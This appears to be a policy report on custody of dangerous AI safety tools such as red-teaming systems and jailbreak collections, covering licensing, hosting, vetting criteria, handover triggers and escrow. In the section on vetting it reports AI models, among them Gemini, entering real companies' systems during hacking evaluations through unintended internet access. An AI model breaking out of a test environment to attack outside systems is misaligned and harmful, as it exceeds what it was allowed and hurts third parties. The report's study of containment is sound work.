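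The documentation for Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* now describes the tool as a collaboration with UK AISI's Red Team, based on earlier work by Anthropic's alignment team. UK AISI includes it in *Inspect Extensions*, a list of additions to the institute's testing software. Anthropic has used Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

In its announcement, Anthropic does not say who runs or funds Meridian Labs, or whether Anthropic will keep contributing money or staff time. These details matter because the purpose of the handover was neutrality, and a nonprofit that depended on one AI company for most of its income would be only a little more independent than the company itself. A developer who copies this arrangement should publish the custodian's funding, its leadership and any continuing support from the developer.

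The handover transferred the power to decide what goes into the official version of Petri. It did not make the tool any more secret. Anyone could already download it, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) had added 70 scenarios to the public version in January. This kind of handover helps a developer whose results people distrust, but it doesn't protect against theft. The invented laboratory could donate development of its message-passing code in this way while putting the auditor's weights under much tighter terms.

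**Donating under a restricted licence.** In 2009, Microsoft gave PhotoDNA, software for finding known images of child sexual abuse, to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). PhotoDNA turns a picture into a numerical fingerprint that still matches after small alterations, so an online service can recognise known illegal images without keeping copies of them. Such software is worth restricting because someone who had it could keep altering a picture until it no longer matched.

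A custodian can also treat PhotoDNA's matching software separately from its list of fingerprints. PhotoDNA's value as a precedent for custody depends on the wording of the licence. A donation may let the recipient use the software but not admit other users, change the code or pass everything to a successor. The word "donated" doesn't establish which of these powers the recipient has, so a developer who wants to follow the example should obtain the terms and check them for each one.

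With hosted access, the custodian keeps the only working copy and can withdraw access by closing an account. It can also offer several tiers from the same weights. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model with different safeguards. Fable is generally available, while Mythos is open only to members of trusted access programmes for work such as cybersecurity. If users held the weights, they could remove the safeguards themselves, and Anthropic could not keep the tiers separate.

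A hosted red-teaming system can leak its attacks, a weakness that a hosted protein model does not share. To test a model, the system has to send it attacks, and whoever runs the model can record them. A dishonest applicant could register a worthless model, ask the custodian to test it, and collect the attacks from its own logs. The custodian could prevent this by testing only models that it runs itself, or by putting both the red-teaming system and the target model inside a secure enclave of the kind OpenMined tried. Hosting also requires the custodian to pay for computing, which can be expensive for a large model.

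**Encrypted queries.** Sometimes users can get the answer they need from a data set without seeing its contents. SecureDNA, a project that MIT's Media Lab launched in 2019, screens DNA orders this way. Epstein and colleagues explain that the software breaks each order into fragments and compares them with fragments from potential bioweapons while both the order and the database remain encrypted. This keeps the customer's design private and prevents anyone from using the database as a guide to dangerous sequences. The software was still free in April 2026.

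This protects the list well, but someone must still decide what goes on it. In an early proposal, SecureDNA would let a minimum number of authorised experts add a newly recognised hazard without telling anyone else. That avoids advertising the hazard, but outsiders cannot check whether the experts were right, and customers may have trouble finding out why their orders were blocked.

Even with encryption, a custodian needs to know who is querying the database, because every answer reveals a little about its contents and a user with unlimited queries could gradually map it. In version 1.0.8 of SecureDNA's software, the authentication protocol worked in only one direction, so the servers holding the hazard database did not identify who was communicating with them. A custodian that wants to limit each user's queries needs to fix that kind of flaw first.

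The invented laboratory could use encrypted queries to let a company check whether an incoming prompt matches a known jailbreak without seeing the list of jailbreaks. This would catch exact copies and close variants. But an attacker can reword a prompt in many ways, so the method would probably miss more than it does with short fragments of DNA.

**Transfer to a government body.** In one of Carter's two case studies from US national laboratories, a laboratory built a detailed model of how epidemics would spread through the US population. Only federal agencies may use the model's results. An agency asks about a scenario, the laboratory runs the model, and its staff explain the results in a series of briefings. The model itself stays at the laboratory. But it needs so much computing power that requests pile up, and the researchers have few journals in which to publish.

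The other laboratory gives outsiders different levels of access to its biodefence resources. It has published some in full and plans to share its AI design systems with vetted collaborators. Outsiders can use the systems that connect AI to laboratory experiments only on site and under supervision. Few nonprofits could provide supervised access of this kind.

The first laboratory built its model for a government sponsor, and the second developed many of its resources with academic and industry partners, so neither case shows a private developer handing a finished tool to a government. A developer considering such a handover should ask what else the government might do with the material, since a security agency could have its own uses for working attacks on AI models. Trust is also a problem for users. One of Carter's contributors said that some scientists hesitate to identify themselves for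 fear that their research interests will make them a target for funding cuts or intimidation.

A developer who publishes a tool gives up every power over it at once. In return, the tool remains available after the developer is gone, without needing a custodian or a budget, and strangers can improve it. For example, *a multi agent extension for petri*, a LessWrong post, describes outsiders adding the ability to test several AI agents together, which they could do because Petri's code is open. Publication is sensible for anything at level 1, and it leaves the custodian with less to guard.

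Deletion does little when other copies or the ingredients remain, as with the jailbreaks that MLCommons collected. If the laboratory destroyed the auditor's weights but kept the code and the attack prompts, anyone who obtained both could train a similar auditor. Deletion works best on things that are dangerous, hard to recreate and of little further use to defenders, such as the harmful answers in old transcripts. It is a poor choice for a record of unfixed failures, because the weaknesses would remain and defenders would not know about them.

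### How the number of copies changes the risk

The forms also differ in how many copies they create, and simple arithmetic shows why that matters. Suppose each copy of a tool has a 1% chance of leaking in any year, and that leaks happen independently. With a single copy, the yearly risk is 1%. With twenty copies, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.99 multiplied by itself twenty times, or about 0.82. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

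1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18, or about 18% a year.

Since nobody can reverse a leak, the risk also accumulates over time. On these assumptions, a single copy has about a 10% chance of leaking over ten years. If a custodian sends the tool to twenty users, the chance that at least one of their copies leaks over the next ten years is about 87%.

The 1% is invented, and the real figure for any given tool is unknown. The risk also varies between copies, since a custodian with a security team may guard its copy far better than a university group does. If each of the twenty users had a 5% yearly risk, the combined yearly risk would be about 64%. Recipients can also make further copies without the custodian knowing.

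The assumption that copies leak independently is also doubtful. If all twenty users store their copies with the same cloud provider, one break-in could expose every copy. Shared weaknesses make leaks cluster, so with the same 1% risk per copy, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be lower than 18%. It would be 1% in the extreme case where either all the copies leak or none does. This offers a custodian little reassurance, because it seldom knows which weaknesses its users share.

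The sum also makes hosted access look better than it is, because it counts only files. A single hosted copy that many people use is a more attractive target than any one of twenty scattered copies, and users can still leak the tool's output. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest hiding marks in data, which could trace a leaked copy to the person who received it, but they concede that such marks are hard to preserve when someone edits the data. Marks may deter careless or dishonest users, but they cannot recover leaked material.

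### What restriction costs defenders

Restricting a tool slows down the people it was meant to help. Bloomfield and colleagues point to the US National Institutes of Health, where committees can take months to decide who may see human genetic data. Scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary, and appeals are difficult or impossible. A defender who needs to fix a newly discovered jailbreak could not wait months for access. Restriction also makes replication harder, because scientists who cannot examine a tool have to trust the people who can.

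Developers also have little personal reason to restrict access to their tools. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), an academic at the University of Virginia who sits on promotion committees writes that these committees reward published papers, open code and open weights. It took years to get them to value open-source software at all, and most would not count a managed release as a comparable achievement. Running a hosted service also costs money long after a grant ends. The academic doubts that NTI's recommendations will take hold in academic laboratories, where most of the newest model development happens.

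Carter replies that hosting can widen use. A free download is of little use to someone who lacks the computers to run it or the skill to set it up. An API can provide the computing and remove the need for setup, and several of Carter's interviewees cited Galaxy, a shared platform for biological software, as an example. A small hospital or a university in a poorer country might get more from a hosted tool with simple registration than from a free download it cannot run.

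This argument is convincing for people who only want to use the tool, but less so for those who want to take it apart, because an API hides what a sceptical reviewer needs to inspect. Carter partly accepts this, and asks custodians to treat peer review, replication and further development as legitimate reasons for full access. But each grant of full access creates another copy of the tool, which reduces some of the security that justified hosting it. Reviewers could instead inspect the tool inside a trusted research environment, though this would mean more work for everyone.

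How much restrictions hurt defenders also depends on timing. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen that is already causing a serious outbreak, because fast sharing then does more good than secrecy. An AI custodian could write a similar exception into its terms for jailbreaks that criminals are already using widely, since withholding them from the companies under attack protects nobody.

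## Vetting the organisation that will hold the tool

A restricted donation, a hosted service and an encrypted query system all leave a working copy with the custodian. A developer who chooses one of them relies on the custodian's security and judgement, perhaps for longer than the developer will exist to check on the custodian. The best evidence of the ways capable organisations fail comes from AI testing and state intelligence. No custodian in either field lost a donated safety tool, so the lessons apply only by analogy.

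### Failures by experienced organisations

Irregular is a startup that tests AI models for dangerous hacking abilities before release. In 2026, models from four of its customers got into real organisations' systems during its tests. Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* quotes Meta's spokesperson, who said "a misconfiguration by Irregular" gave one of Meta's models internet access. On 18 September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered the protected systems of three companies in May after treating them as authorised targets. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google said that the model stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies, and that it did no damage.

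According to Irregular, human error gave a fictional target company a name that matched a real internet domain. Some test environments also had internet access, which CyberScoop quotes Irregular as saying was "unintentionally made available". Irregular says it has fixed the known issues, notified the affected parties and added safeguards. In a statement reported in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), it stressed that no model had escaped from a sealed test environment.

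Irregular also describes the cases at all four companies as one issue, but a critic named Woodward told The Record that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". The distinction matters when vetting a custodian because an organisation that makes the same mistake in several customers' tests probably has no routine check that would catch it. Anthropic's account, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler summarises it, also suggests that such a check was missing. Anthropic's earliest incident dated to April, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the live connection until extra monitoring revealed it. The models were told they had no internet access, but apparently nobody had tested this.

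The AI companies share some of the responsibility. Anthropic says it ran these tests without the monitoring it uses on its public models, and that this monitoring would have blocked the behaviour. Public bodies face this problem too. The Record reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took hostile action against real software developers during an evaluation in which UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. A custodian that hosts a red-teaming system would run the same risk, since an unintended connection could let the system attack strangers.

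A developer should not accept an organisation's size or security clearances as proof that it can keep a tool safe. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had stricter staff checks and a larger budget than any nonprofit custodian is likely to have, yet in April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a collection of hacking tools that researchers traced to the agency. Nobody has publicly established how the group got them. Microsoft had released a fix in March for the most serious flaw the tools exploited, but in May criminals or state hackers used one of the tools to spread the WannaCry ransomware to computers without the fix, including many in British hospitals.

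According to press reports, the NSA had also used that flaw for years before Microsoft learned of it. A holder that has its own use for an attack has a reason to leave the underlying weakness unfixed.

### A procedure for judging a candidate

Before approaching any candidate, the developer should write down what would disqualify one. Otherwise it will be tempted to relax the rules for an organisation it already likes. The developer can then ask for documents, pay an outside specialist to test the candidate's security, and run a trial with a harmless imitation of the tool. Someone with no stake in the result should record the decision and the reasons for it.

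The table sets out nine criteria. The conditions in the last column are suggestions and do not come from an official standard.

| Criterion | Question | Evidence to ask for | What should disqualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Does holding the tool serve the organisation's mission? | Charter, list of activities, board's written approval | It would profit from using the tool for attacks, or from keeping weaknesses unfixed |
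| Technical skill | Can its staff run the tool and recognise a dangerous request? | Results of a trial, names and available hours of the staff responsible | Nobody on the staff understands the tool, and it has no plan to hire someone who does |
| Information security | Could it prevent a theft or an accidental connection, or at least notice one? | Recent tests by outsiders, list of past incidents, proof of repairs | It refuses outside testing or has a serious weakness it has not fixed |
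| Independence | Can the developer, or a company whose products the tool tests, influence its decisions? | Sources of income, contracts, outside interests of board and staff | A tested company can reward, punish or replace the people who decide |
| Staff screening | Who can reach the tool, and how has the organisation checked them? | Screening policy, access list, procedure for leavers | Unchecked staff or contractors have access, or one person can copy the tool unnoticed |
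| Legal capacity | Can it lawfully hold the tool and enforce its terms against users? | Registration papers, legal advice on export controls, insurance | It may not hold the material, or cannot sign a binding agreement |
| Country and government demands | Who could force it to hand over the tool, and would the developer find out? | Legal advice for each country where it has staff or servers, record of past demands | A government that the developer has ruled out could compel it to hand over the tool |
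| Finances | Could it keep the tool safe if its largest funder left? | Recent accounts, reserves, a budget for custody | It could not pay for secure storage long enough to find a successor |
| Record | How has it treated sensitive material and its own mistakes? | References, incident reports, accounts from people affected | It concealed a serious incident or lied about one |

A trial can show a candidate's technical skill better than a list of qualifications can. The developer could send the candidate harmless files and several invented requests for access, some of which a careful custodian should refuse. The candidate's reasons for each decision would reveal more than the number of refusals, since an organisation could refuse every doubtful request without understanding any of them.

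To check information security, the developer should ask an outsider to try to reach the internet from inside the supposedly sealed environment, and to repeat the test whenever the custodian changes its setup. This test could have revealed Irregular's problem before a model did. The developer should also ask how the custodian would notice that someone had copied the tool, and how soon it would warn the companies at risk. A fix released before a leak does little for people who have not installed it, so even a few weeks' warning is valuable.

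The custodian's independence from the developer matters most when the handover is meant to make results more credible, as it was when Meridian Labs took over Petri. It matters less if the developer is closing. Independence from the companies whose products the tool tests always matters, because these companies may want to see the test early or keep a bad result quiet.

An organisation with staff in two countries may face demands from both governments. Irregular, for example, has offices in Israel and the United States. A close relationship with one government can also create obligations. Wilson Sonsini's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* warns that companies chosen for early access to powerful models may have to disclose sensitive information and agree to keep collaborating with the government. A developer may find this acceptable, or even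 welcome, but it should decide which governments it would trust with the tool before it hears from a candidate's lawyers which ones could demand it.

An honest report of a mistake should count in a candidate's favour, since a spotless record may only mean that nobody was looking for mistakes. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Irregular told all the affected AI companies about the problem in late July. Google's case became public only in September, and Google said it had seen no need to announce it. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, describes how the public learned of the cases in stages as each company disclosed its own. A custody agreement should therefore specify who will inform the public after an incident, and by when.

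Under these criteria, Irregular's misconfiguration would rule it out as a custodian, but only until an outsider had confirmed the repair. Irregular's statement that it has no open issues is not enough by itself, because it was also unaware of the original fault. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google worked with Irregular to change the testing process. This is better evidence, although Google is a customer with its own reasons to want the matter closed.

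### Why some criteria should be pass-or-fail

Choosing a custodian by its total score can hide a fatal weakness in one area behind strengths in others. For example, a developer might score two hypothetical candidates, Alder and Birch, from 0 to 10 on every criterion and choose the one with the higher total. Alder is a respected institute with excellent staff and plenty of money, but it keeps sensitive files on an ordinary office network. Birch is less impressive in most respects but has good security. Alder could still get the higher total.

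| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Information security (out of 10) | 2 | 8 |
| Other eight criteria combined (out of 80) | 70 | 55 |
| Total (out of 90) | 72 | 63 |
| Meets a minimum of 6 for security | No | Yes |

Alder wins on points. But suppose its poor security means a 10% chance of theft each year, while Birch's chance is 1%. Over five years, the chance of at least one theft is:

Alder: 1 − 0.90⁵ ≈ 41%

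Birch: 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 5%

Alder's healthy accounts and helpful lawyers do nothing to reduce the 41%, and nobody can recall the tool after a theft.

Giving security more weight helps only partly. If it counted three times as much as each other criterion, Birch would beat Alder by 79 to 76, but a third candidate with Alder's security and full marks for everything else would beat Birch by 86 to 79. The developer could keep raising the weight until no such candidate could win, but a minimum security score is a simpler way to achieve this, and it lets candidates see in advance what they need.

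A criterion should be pass-or-fail if failing it could cause irreversible harm that the organisation's other strengths would not prevent. Information security, staff screening and exposure to an unacceptable government clearly qualify. A hostile purpose, control by a company that the tool tests, and a lack of legal capacity also qualify, because each could put the tool or its results in the wrong hands however well the rest of the organisation works.

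The developer can award points for things that money or time can improve before the handover. A candidate with modest technical skill can hire someone, and a funder can strengthen weak finances. A short record should also lower a candidate's score but not disqualify it, or no new organisation could qualify. IBBIS was new when it took on Microsoft's material. Each of these three criteria still has a disqualifying condition in the table, and the points measure how far a candidate is above that threshold.

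A minimum score may exclude a candidate that is as safe as one just above the line, because assessors cannot measure security precisely enough to know that a 5 is worse than a 6. The developer can reduce this problem by making the minimum a pass-or-fail test, such as whether outside testers managed to remove a dummy file without anyone noticing. A candidate that fails should be able to fix the fault and try again.

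### How official schemes choose trusted organisations

No official scheme covers custody of dangerous safety tools, but several US schemes select organisations for related roles in AI. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs federal agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", which are AI models whose hacking abilities exceed a threshold the government sets through a classified process. A developer may give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and may work with the government to choose those partners.

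Under the order, early access for trusted partners is meant to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, but the order has no criteria for choosing those partners. It mentions confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements for the government's own access but doesn't extend them to the partners. It also bars using the section to create mandatory licensing for new models.

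The missing criteria may be in the framework itself, but outsiders cannot check. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had finalised the framework in August without releasing it. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), it was still not public on 13 October. For now, a developer can therefore learn very little from a candidate's status as a trusted partner, because nobody outside the process knows what the candidate had to prove.

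The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy nonprofit, published *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* on 9 October 2026. In it, Mingyan Liu proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publish criteria for trusted partners after a period of public comment. A partner would need a specific function in protecting critical infrastructure, enough security to protect its access to the models, and a public benefit that matches its commercial advantage. It would also have to log its use of the models and accept responsibility for that use. FAS estimates that the criteria would cost $2.5 million to write and under $1 million a year to update. It also wants partners to be re-evaluated periodically.

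The proposal would let a partner have a commercial relationship with the AI developer, as long as the partner was not chosen because of that relationship. This is sensible for a hospital or power company defending its own network, since nobody else relies on its opinion of the model. A custodian that decides who may test a company's products needs to be more independent of that company.

California has gone further on independence. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws on auditing AI, SB 813 and AB 1405. Under SB 813 (final text in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), a state agency will designate "independent verification organisations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. These organisations must not depend on the companies they assess for their operations or management. They may charge those companies a market rate, but the payment must not depend on the result.

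AB 1405 covers anyone who audits an AI system's internal controls for compliance with state law. According to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not assess work they materially designed or operated. Anyone who worked on the subject of an audit for the company in the previous twelve months may not take part, and auditors may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. Licensed accountants satisfy these rules by following their profession's standards.

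| Criterion | FAS proposal | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A specific function in protecting critical infrastructure | Not covered | Not covered |
| Technical skill | Not covered | Staff with enough technical expertise | A team with the skills for the audit |
| Information security | Enough to protect access to the models | Lapses count towards suspension | Not covered |
| Independence | A commercial tie cannot be the reason for selection | No dependence on the assessed company, no pay tied to results | No interest that would impair objectivity, no audit of one's own work |
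| Staff screening | Not covered | Not covered | Recent work for the audited company only |
| Finances | Not covered | Yearly report on funding changes that affect independence | Not covered |
| Record | Significant contributions to critical infrastructure | Misstatements and poor conduct count towards suspension | State keeps reports of misconduct |
| Legal capacity and government demands | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

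A developer can borrow the Californian rules on independence almost word for word. The ban on auditing one's own work is particularly useful, because a custodian that helped to build a tool may be reluctant to accept that it doesn't work. That concern applies to IBBIS, whose technical lead co-wrote the study behind its collection. The rule on payment is a good compromise. Few custodians could survive without any money from developers, but they can refuse money that a developer could withdraw after an unwelcome decision.

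None of these schemes covers which governments could force an organisation to hand over what it holds, so a developer has to investigate this itself. The omission is unsurprising, since governments run the schemes or would run them.

A developer also cannot yet use the Californian laws to find a candidate. The state has until 1 January 2028 to develop its criteria and application requirements under SB 813. It has until 1 January 2029 to open the AB 1405 registry, and unregistered auditors may not carry out covered audits from that date. Registration will be weak evidence of quality, because auditors will register by providing their business details and descriptions of their services and methods. The state must also publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

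### When only insiders qualify

Strict vetting may leave only a handful of organisations, most of which already know each other. Few bodies have secure buildings, screened staff and experience with dangerous material, and those that do usually got them by working for governments or large technology companies. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all used Irregular, which suggests that the market for this work is already small. When everyone relies on one organisation, a single mistake can affect them all at once.

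According to the Federation of American Scientists, the US cybersecurity agency CISA never published clear criteria for joining the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which it set up in 2021 to work with industry. The collaborative's first members were mostly large cloud and security companies, including Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services. CISA's advisory committee later urged it to clarify the requirements. Tom's Hardware reports a warning from Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the government could use its say over trusted partners as a political weapon.

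Published criteria answer part of this objection, because outsiders can see what they lack and work towards it. But a small nonprofit may know exactly which security system it needs and still be unable to afford it. Carter recommends that funders pay for new managed access platforms in biology where they are needed and provide cheap computing to developers who follow the rules. Similar funding in AI would probably widen the choice of custodians more than lowering standards would.

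**Joint custody** can let organisations share a responsibility that none of them could carry safely alone. Giving each a full copy would make matters worse, because a thief could choose the weakest. The developer can instead encrypt the tool and split the key into three shares, so that any two can unlock it. Suppose each of the three custodians has a 5% chance of a break-in during a year, and that break-ins happen independently. The chance that a thief gets at least two shares is:

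3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007, or about 0.7%.

The tool also survives if one custodian closes. The arithmetic understates the risk if the three share a weakness, such as the same security contractor, and a shared weakness is quite likely in a small field. The split protects the tool only while it is in storage. To run it, someone has to combine two shares on one machine, and whoever controls that machine could copy the tool. Joint custody therefore suits a tool kept in reserve much better than one that people use every day.

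**An outside audit** gives newcomers something to show in place of a reputation. Under FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, independent assessors test a service and write a security report, and a federal official then decides whether to accept the risk. A developer could divide the work the same way by hiring an auditor to test the candidate and making the decision itself.

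The FAS memo recommends that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess AI models, because AI companies do not fund them. These centres might also audit a custodian well, but they must fully disclose their activities to the agencies that sponsor them. A developer that wants to keep the tool from those agencies should choose a different auditor. Any audit describes the organisation only as it was on the day of the visit, so the developer should ask for a written list of what the auditor could not examine, as AB 1405 will require of auditors in California.

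**A probation period** lets a new custodian build a record. The developer could first hand over the harmless code and test instructions, watch for a year how the custodian stores them and answers requests, and transfer the dangerous parts only after a second security test. During that year the custodian should receive nothing whose loss would be serious, because it may still have a copy if it fails probation. Good conduct with harmless material is weak evidence of how well it would protect dangerous material from a determined thief. The developer also has to start the probation while it still has enough money to supervise the full year.

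An audit followed by probation best suits a small, sound organisation, with joint custody of the most dangerous parts if they can stay in storage. If no candidate passes even with these measures, the developer should hand over less before it considers lowering the minimum standard. It could give a custodian the parts that would do little harm if stolen, report unfixed weaknesses directly to the companies that can fix them, and destroy any model weights that nobody can guard.

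## Setting the trigger and carrying out the handover

A developer that has found a suitable custodian may still want to keep the tool for as long as it can. A working fallback plan names the event that triggers the handover and the person who decides whether that event has happened, rather than just promising that the custodian will take over "if necessary". It also ensures that the custodian can get a copy of the tool and legally use it without the developer's help. Neither AI nor biosecurity has a well-documented case of such a plan taking effect. The closest working example comes from the administration of internet domain names.

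### How ICANN replaces a failed registry

ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates domain names, contracts with companies called registries to run endings such as .desi. If a registry fails, every website under its endings could become unreachable. ICANN's *Base Registry Agreement* (2026) therefore requires a registry to start depositing copies of its data with an outside agent within fourteen days of an ending's launch. According to ICANN's *FAQ About Emergency Back-end Registry Operators (EBERO)*, three experienced operators already hold five-year contracts to take over the critical functions of any registry that fails.

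The triggers are measurable. The clause reproduced in Law Insider's *Emergency Thresholds* sets the limit at four hours of downtime a week for the service that turns names into addresses. Under a related clause in Law Insider's *Emergency Escalation initiated by ICANN*, ICANN contacts the registry and helps to find the fault when downtime reaches 10% of that limit, or 24 minutes. At four hours, ICANN may order a takeover, but it does not have to.

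In February 2017, Chan's *GDD Response to EBERO questions* passed on ICANN's answer that registries had reached an emergency threshold 27 times and that ICANN had never declared a takeover. Many of the domain endings involved had no registered names. In the other cases, ICANN judged that helping the existing operator would cause less disruption than replacing it. A measured threshold therefore seems to work better as an alarm than as an automatic switch. But one participant in the same discussion pointed out that nobody could tell whether the takeover process was good enough, because it had never run. Another said that ICANN did not directly monitor one of the critical functions, so the real number of failures might be higher.

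ICANN has used the process since then. Domain Incite's *CIRA replaces CORE as emergency backup registry* reports that .wed was the first ending to enter it, after its registry went out of business in 2017. ICANN later took over .nowruz, which had barely a dozen names, because the registry kept failing to provide its public ownership records, according to Domain Incite's *ICANN takes over gTLD after Whois failures*. By contrast, ICANN's *DESI to be Placed in the Emergency Back-End Registry Operator Program* (2023) explains that the .desi registry had no technical fault and itself asked to give up its nearly 1,900 names. A fallback plan for a safety tool should also let the developer request a handover, since a developer that knows it is failing can save time by saying so.

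### Comparing triggers

The table compares seven possible triggers for a safety tool. The safeguards in the last column are suggestions.

| Trigger | Who certifies it | How easy it is to check | How it can go wrong | How to stop a false trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | The custodian | Very easy | The developer fails earlier, or keeps postponing the date | Put the date in the contract and require both parties to agree to any change |
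| Missed check-ins | The custodian | Easy | Staff forget, or an attacker blocks the messages | Wait for several misses, then telephone and visit |
| Loss of funding | An outside accountant | Fairly easy with access to the accounts | The developer hides bad news | State a minimum reserve and allow a short time to restore it |
| Failed security review | An independent tester | Fairly hard | The developer chooses a lenient tester, or a rival exaggerates a fault | Name the tester in advance and allow one repair and retest |
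| Dangerous test result | An expert panel | Hard | The developer disputes the result or stops testing | Have a second team repeat the test |
| Board decision | The board and an outside witness | Easy | A board under pressure delays, or a new board acts in bad faith | Require a large majority and the witness's signature |
| Insolvency | A court, once the developer files for bankruptcy | Easy after filing, harder before | It comes too late, and the law may block the transfer | Check the court's records |

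The handover can be triggered by a fixed date or by a dangerous test result. A date can't be faked, but it has no connection with danger. A dangerous test result is a much better reason for a handover, but it is much easier to dispute and gives the developer an incentive to stop testing. The agreement can counter that incentive by treating a test that is six months overdue as failed.

A fixed date is a poor trigger for returning a tool to its developer. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses a plan in which the United States would deposit money or other assets with a third party as a guarantee of good behaviour in AI development. If the assets came back on a set date, or when AI reached a set level, the government could wait for them and then break its promise. A developer that handed over a tool because of poor security could wait out a two-year term without fixing its security. It should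 have to pass a new security review before it gets the tool back.

A trigger based on missed check-ins suits a small developer that might disappear without telling anyone. Suppose the developer must send the custodian a message each month and forgets 5% of the time. If one missed message triggers the plan, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%. Requiring three missed messages in a row cuts that chance to about 0.1% but delays the response by two months. These figures assume that misses are independent, which they may not be. A sole founder in hospital will miss all three, so somebody should visit before the custodian acts.

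A false trigger does limited damage if it only moves the tool to a vetted custodian. It does far more damage if the plan ends in publication, since nobody can recall the copies. No plan should automatically publish dangerous material when a developer goes silent.

A small developer could combine several of these triggers. Missed check-ins or low reserves would start an inquiry, and a named outsider would have a fixed number of days to decide whether to hand over the tool. If nobody had decided by a final date, the handover would go ahead.

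### How software escrow works

*Escrow* is a standard way to make such plans enforceable in commercial software. A supplier deposits a copy of its product with a third party, which may release it only when agreed conditions are met. Customers ask for this because they often receive software in a form they can run but not repair.

The process starts with a three-party agreement. In an example from South Australia's Department for Infrastructure and Transport, the parties are the software's owner, the government body that uses it, and an escrow agent that holds the source code (the version programmers can read and change).

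The supplier then makes the deposit. According to *Software Source Code Escrow Agreements*, a guide from the US law firm Kilpatrick Townsend, it should contain everything a reasonably technical person needs to run, maintain and modify the software without help, including the code, the instructions for turning it into a working program, the documentation and any third-party software. Escrow London's *SaaS Escrow Single Beneficiary Agreement Template* allows twenty business days for the first deposit and requires a fresh copy after each new release. The supplier must also get permission from the owners of any components it did not write.

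Next, the agent verifies the deposit. In another of its agreements, Escrow London commits to "Integrity Testing". The parties should agree on what such a test covers, because checking that the files are complete and readable proves much less than having someone unfamiliar with the code build the working program from them.

The parties argue most about the release conditions. *Please Release my Escrow* (2021), by the escrow company Escode, lists three standard ones: the supplier breaches the licence agreement, stops operating normally, or goes bankrupt. Escode finds these changed in almost every agreement it sees in legal review. In a guide reprinted in Contreras's *Bankruptcy and Insolvency Issues* (2022), the licensing lawyer Heather Meeker finds that suppliers rarely object to release if they are liquidated, but resist release if they are acquired, because that condition would put buyers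 off.

When a customer believes a release condition has been met, it notifies the agent and the supplier. One template, *Software Source Code Escrow Agreement*, gives the supplier ten business days to send contrary instructions. Contreras explains that agents are so wary of liability that any objection will usually stop a release until a court orders it. This protects well against a false trigger, but it also lets a stubborn developer, or whoever has bought the developer, block a genuine one for a long time. Meeker says customers usually want fast arbitration for this reason. A safety agreement could name a technically competent arbitrator in advance and set a deadline for the decision.

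Escrow often disappoints even when the release goes smoothly. Meeker reports that suppliers fail to update their deposits, that source code is often poorly documented, and that customers lack the staff to use it. Software that runs as a cloud service is nearly impossible to capture in a deposit. A red-teaming system that sends requests to another company's AI model has a similar problem, because the deposit cannot contain that model and the model's owner may retire it.

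### Who would demand the release

A company whose payroll depends on a piece of software will notice when support stops, and it will pay a lawyer to get the source code. A safety fallback mostly protects people who have never heard of the tool, so they are unlikely to press for its release. The custodian may not press for it either, since release would bring it more work, higher costs and some legal risk.

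Escrow agreements can limit enforcement to very few people. Under one SourceFile agreement, only customers with a licence in force, no breach of its terms, and all fees paid may demand a release. The agent owes no duties to other customers, and the public has no role. In the domain name system, ICANN fills this gap because it can declare an emergency itself and has contracts with both the failed registry and its replacement. A developer needs a similar party, perhaps a funder or another nonprofit, with a written right to demand release and enough money to go to court.

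Ordinary escrow security may also be too weak. Under the template with the ten-day period, the agent agrees to guard the deposit as it guards its own equally sensitive documents, in a secure, climate-controlled store. That may be adequate for payroll software, but an escrow agent that can read working attacks on AI models needs the same vetting as a custodian. The developer can avoid the need for that vetting by encrypting the deposit and giving the key to other people.

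### Insolvency under US law

Bankruptcy is one of the least reliable triggers for a handover in the United States, though it seems an obvious choice. Contreras explains that a filing moves the company's property into an estate held for the benefit of its creditors. In a liquidation, under Chapter 7 of the Bankruptcy Code, a trustee sells the property. In a reorganisation, under Chapter 11, the company usually keeps operating and has powers over its contracts similar to a trustee's. In both cases, an *automatic stay* forbids others to take or control the estate's property without the court's permission. A custodian that collected the tool the day after the filing could therefore break the law, even if the company had promised in writing to hand it over.

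Section 365 of the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy* lets the trustee, with the court's approval, reject an executory contract, which is broadly one where both sides still have something left to do. An agreement to transfer a tool later, in return for the custodian's promise to look after it, could well be such a contract. After a rejection, the custodian can claim money alongside the other creditors, but that does not stop a dangerous tool from reaching someone who would misuse it.

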